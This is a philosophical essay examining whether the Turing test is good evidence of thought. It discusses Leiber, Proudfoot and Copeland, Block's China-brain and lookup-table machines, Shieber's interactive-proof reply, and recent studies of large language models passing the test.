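Calling the problem one of engineering assumes that some machine could do what a mind does. Leiber's 1991 argument that every mind is equivalent to some Turing machine supports this assumption, and it relies on the Church-Turing thesis. As Proudfoot and Copeland state it, the thesis is that if an algorithm can calculate how a system behaves, a Turing machine can simulate that system. An algorithm is a procedure that reaches its result in a finite number of steps, where no step requires insight and it is always clear what to do next. A Turing machine carries out algorithms by reading and writing symbols on an unlimited tape according to fixed rules.

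Leiber reasoned that since a Turing machine can reproduce any formal system, it can also reproduce any nervous system or mind, insofar as these have a determinate structure. He added that the brain does the work with many parallel processes and shortcuts.

Proudfoot and Copeland object that the inference works only if an algorithm can calculate what the brain does. A determinate structure doesn't guarantee this, as Turing's 1936 work shows. All the infinite sequences of 0s and 1s that a Turing machine can print can be put in a list. Taking the first digit of the first sequence, the second digit of the second, and so on, and switching each one gives a new sequence. It differs from every sequence on the list in at least one place, so no Turing machine can print it, even though every digit in it is fixed.

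Proudfoot and Copeland argue that although a brain meets only finitely many inputs in a lifetime, the inputs it *could* meet may be unlimited, as the sentences of English are, and so may its possible internal states. This is their reply to the objection that a brain is finite and an algorithm can always handle finitely many cases by looking up the answers in a table. They also describe a kind of neural network in which a cell fires only if all the relationships of a certain sort within a cluster of cells satisfy some condition. For some of these networks, no algorithm can calculate the behavior. Whether real nerve tissue could work this way is unknown, and only research on the brain can settle it. Proudfoot and Copeland add that Searle made the same mistake as Leiber when he wrote in 1992 that the thesis trivially implies that a computer can simulate the brain.

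Their criticism seems right, but it does little to weaken the real-time requirement. Even if the brain is computable, the thesis sets no limit on how long the simulation may take, so it could not show that a machine would pass in time. A machine also doesn't have to simulate a brain to pass. There are only finitely many typed conversations of limited length, so a table of sensible replies to all of them is possible in principle, even if the brain is not computable. Ned Block used such a table to argue against the test. Leiber could hardly rely on it himself, because he had asked for a machine that could really pass, and whether anyone can build one is also an empirical question.

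## Do imaginary machines that pass without thinking refute the test?

Ned Block described two imaginary systems that behave like a thinking person but, he argued, lack something a person has. In the first, from 1978, the people of China act out the workings of one person's mind. In the second, from 1981, a machine converses by looking up stored replies. The second case is the more serious problem for the Turing test. Saygin and colleagues say that Leiber's 1995 paper mainly answers the first, but that his reply also applies to the second.

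### The population of China

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block argued against functionalism, a theory of what mental states are. It holds that pain, for example, is whatever state plays a certain causal role between what happens to a person, their other mental states and what they do. It doesn't matter whether neurons, silicon chips or people play that role. Block thought the theory suffered from "liberalism", meaning that it grants mental states to things that have none, as the University of Notre Dame's *Functionalism and qualia* explains.

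In Block's example, a billion people carry two-way radios that connect them to one another and to an artificial body. Satellites display letters that everyone in China can see. Together the people do the work of a brain. Pautz and Stoljar's *Introduction* quotes Block as saying that the system could be functionally equivalent to you for perhaps an hour. Yet he doubts that it has any "qualitative states", such as the feeling of pain.

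If the artificial body spent that hour at a teleprinter, it would presumably type what you would have typed and pass the test. Block doubts that the system feels, but the test is for thinking, so a critic needs a further argument that nothing can think without feeling. The system also copies a mind's organization, not just its behavior, so someone who believes that thinking depends on what goes on inside could accept that the whole system thinks, much as Searle's critics said of the Chinese room.

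*Four Challenges to Functionalism* concedes that the story is unrealistic. China has too few people, the process would be far too slow, and the citizens would get bored and careless. Leiber made the same kind of complaint. If a billion people each performed one operation a second, they would need more than eleven days to match one second of a brain working at the rate Dennett cited, 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. They would need about 114 years to get through the hour.

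Paul and Patricia Churchland thought a billion people would be far too few to represent the complexity of a mind. According to Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, they claimed it would take at least 10<sup>30,000,000</sup>. Nobody can picture a crowd of that size, so it is hard to see why we should trust our intuitions about whether it has a mind.

*Four Challenges to Functionalism* replies that the story is still intelligible, so we can fairly ask whether the system would have mental states like ours. This reply is a good defense of an argument against functionalism, because functionalism is a claim about what mental states are in every possible case. But it gives an interrogator no reason to suspect that the player in the next room is a billion people with radios.

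### The lookup-table machine

Block's 1981 article explains how the two cases are connected. Some functionalists had responded to examples like the China case by accepting the consequence. If they discovered that a team of tiny people was operating their best friend, they said, they would still consider him intelligent, because internal differences that never affect behavior are irrelevant to intelligence. Block wanted an example in which the internal difference plainly was relevant. His machine works as follows:

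1. A typist can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite.
2. A team of programmers picks out every conversation in which at least one party talks sensibly, and records them all. To keep the replies consistent, the team might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. The interrogator types a sentence. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types out the second sentence.
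4. The interrogator types another sentence. The machine finds the conversations that begin with all three sentences and types out the fourth, and so on.

This machine would answer sensibly whatever the interrogator typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence of his own ability. Block would credit a programmed machine with intelligence of its own if it could learn and solve problems by general principles.

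Some critics have doubted that the machine would behave as well as Block supposes. Saygin and colleagues describe a 1982 reply by Richardson, who pointed out that people constantly understand and produce sentences they have never met before, and adapt when the subject changes. He doubted that any list could do the same. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, argues that the machine's linguistic behavior shows its lack of intelligence, so nobody needs to look at its inner workings. Block had considered the obvious objection that the table could contain nothing about this week's news. He answered that the machine could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who had missed the last 25 years. This seems a fair answer, since a castaway can think. It is better for Leiber to grant that the machine would pass and ask whether it could exist.

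### Why nobody could build the table

Suppose an interrogator types a hundred words during a conversation, and that at each word there are ten sensible ways to continue. There are then a hundred possibilities for the first two words and 10<sup>100</sup> for all hundred. The table needs an entry for each of these, because any of them might occur. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Even if every atom could hold one entry, the table could cover only eighty words. To cover a hundred, each atom would have to hold 10<sup>20</sup> entries.

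Block himself gives a much larger figure. He starts from George Miller's estimate that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words, and assumes that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> strings. He also describes a smaller version in which the programmers store only one reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's fifty sentences create new branches. By the same arithmetic, this version would still need about 10<sup>750</sup> branches.

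Block suggests other ways to shrink the table. The conversation could be in Basic English, which has only 850 words, though this hardly helps when ten choices per word are already too many. He also points out that people in a real test would misread questions, lose interest and ramble, so a machine that only had to do as well as most people might need only a smaller table and some of ELIZA's tricks. This is more realistic, but it is no longer the machine he described. One would have to build such a hybrid to find out whether it could survive close questioning, which is the sort of evidence Leiber was asking for.

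### Refuting a definition and refuting evidence

Block says the size of the table does not matter, because his argument requires only that the machine be logically possible. He was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and such a claim has to hold in every possible case, including those that the laws of physics rule out.

He is right about this. Suppose someone said that a tree being two hundred years old simply means that it has two hundred rings. We can refute that by imagining a five-year-old tree with two hundred rings, even if no such tree has ever grown. But foresters can still judge a tree's age by counting its rings, because they rely on how trees actually grow. In the same way, the lookup table shows that thinking is not the same as being able to converse, but not that conversation is poor evidence of thought.

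Probabilities make the difference clearer. The strength of a pass as evidence depends on this ratio:

P(pass | the machine thinks) / P(pass | the machine does not think)

The larger the ratio, the stronger the evidence. A lookup table could weaken the evidence by raising the denominator, but only if there were a real chance that the interrogator was talking to one. Nobody can build one, so it barely changes the ratio. A simpler unthinking machine that somebody could build might raise the denominator a great deal.

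In his impersonation argument, Leiber claims that a successful impersonator *must* be able to think. Block's table refutes this if "must" means that the alternative is inconceivable, but not if it means that nobody could build and run a machine that passes without thinking. Leiber's request for a machine that could pass "in real time" fits the second meaning. Even on that meaning, one working machine that passed without thinking would refute him.

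Leiber can even accept Block's main conclusion that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. Block calls this view "psychologism". It is incompatible with behaviorism but not with Leiber's position, because he treated conversation only as evidence of thought.

Block has another example that is harder to dismiss. He imagines a computer that works out what you would say by simulating your neurons, and suggests that it would only be calculating what a thinker would do, without thinking itself. This machine doesn't need an impossibly large memory, and engineers might one day build something like it. However, it is much less obvious that this machine isn't thinking. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber found Block's argument hard to tell apart from Searle's, and reports that Block told him in 2002 that the argument went too far.

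### Shieber's statistical proof

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, uses the size of the table to defend the test. He accepts that Block's machine is logically possible and traces the idea to a 1956 remark by Claude Shannon and John McCarthy. But he argues that passing can show, with only a tiny chance of error, that a machine doesn't rely on such a table.

Shieber borrows the idea of an interactive proof from computer science. Suppose that someone claims that two complicated networks have different structures. You secretly choose one, scramble its layout and ask which it was. The person can work out the answer if the networks differ, but can only guess if they have the same structure, and will then be right half the time. Someone who was guessing would have about a one in a million chance of giving twenty correct answers in a row, so after twenty you have little reason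 to want a proof in the logician's sense.

Shieber applies this to the test in two steps. The first infers a general ability from a sample of conversations. Suppose a machine has the ability if it would respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations, and passes if it responds sensibly in at least three quarters of *k* conversations chosen at random. A machine without the ability then has a probability of less than *e*<sup>−*k*/16</sup> of passing, which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred conversations and about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup> for a thousand. Real interrogators don't choose their questions at random, but Shieber expects them to do better than if they did, since they can follow up on a suspicious answer.

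The second step rules out memorization. A machine that could handle half of all possible conversations by looking them up would have to store half of them, and halving a number like 10<sup>100</sup> makes almost no difference. Shieber therefore estimates how much the universe could store. Using the smallest region that physics allows to hold one bit and a generous estimate of the universe's volume, he gets fewer than 10<sup>200</sup> bits. English carries about one bit of information per character, so a conversation of about 670 characters, or 140 words, would exhaust a table of that size. Speaking that many words takes less than a minute at normal speed. Even if he had underestimated the universe's storage by a thousand orders of magnitude, a conversation of about four minutes would be enough to exhaust it.

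Block had tried to avoid any such limit by imagining infinitely divisible matter, which might let the machine fit inside a human head. Shieber replies that current physics rules this out. Under the holographic principle, the information a region can hold depends on its surface area, however finely its matter divides.

This supplies the calculation that Leiber's complaint about memory needed. As Shieber himself says, it answers Block's argument but does not show that whatever passes the test is intelligent. He has to assume that a machine with a general ability to converse, and without an enormous store of answers, is thinking. Someone who doubts this needs to describe a compact machine that passes without thinking.

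### Language models

Leiber did not discuss large language models, the neural networks behind today's chatbots, which are trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Skeptics can cite these models as a real system instead of an imaginary one.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen tested several programs in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They used three parties, as Turing had. Each interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators chose it as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they chose the real person. They chose Llama 3.1, given the same instructions, 56 percent of the time. Of the two programs included for comparison, they chose ELIZA 23 percent of the time and GPT-4o 21 percent.

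These models are not lookup tables. The version of Llama in the experiment has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which take up about 6.5 trillion bits at sixteen bits each. By Shieber's estimate, a lookup table of that size could cover only the first eight or nine words of a conversation.

They also converse in real time, but whether they pass *reliably* is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy dismisses some earlier successes because the trials were too small to show how an average interrogator would do. One was the program Eugene Goostman, which fooled 33 percent of judges in 2014. Jones and Bergen's experiment is much better in this respect, but their interrogators chose even ELIZA over a human almost a quarter of the time, so the questioning cannot have been very searching. Five minutes is long enough to rule out memorization, but Leiber needs a machine that still passes when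 a determined interrogator keeps probing.

Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, finds that some people think the models have passed and show signs of thinking, some think they have passed without thinking, and others think they have not passed. He attributes much of the disagreement to the judges. "Credulous" judges have a friendly conversation and accept what they read, while "incredulous" ones probe for weaknesses. He thinks the models satisfy only the credulous judges, and he would like to know whether any system passes consistently with many judges. He lists abilities that the models lack, including making and carrying out plans, but concedes that the list may soon be out of date. The item on planning already is, since models now work through long software projects on their own.

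A counterexample to the test must pass it without thinking. To show that a language model doesn't think, skeptics often say that it only predicts the next word. Rapaport doubts that the models are intelligent, but he thinks this description is incomplete. If someone asked what he was doing, "firing neurons" could be a true answer, but he would also be writing an essay.
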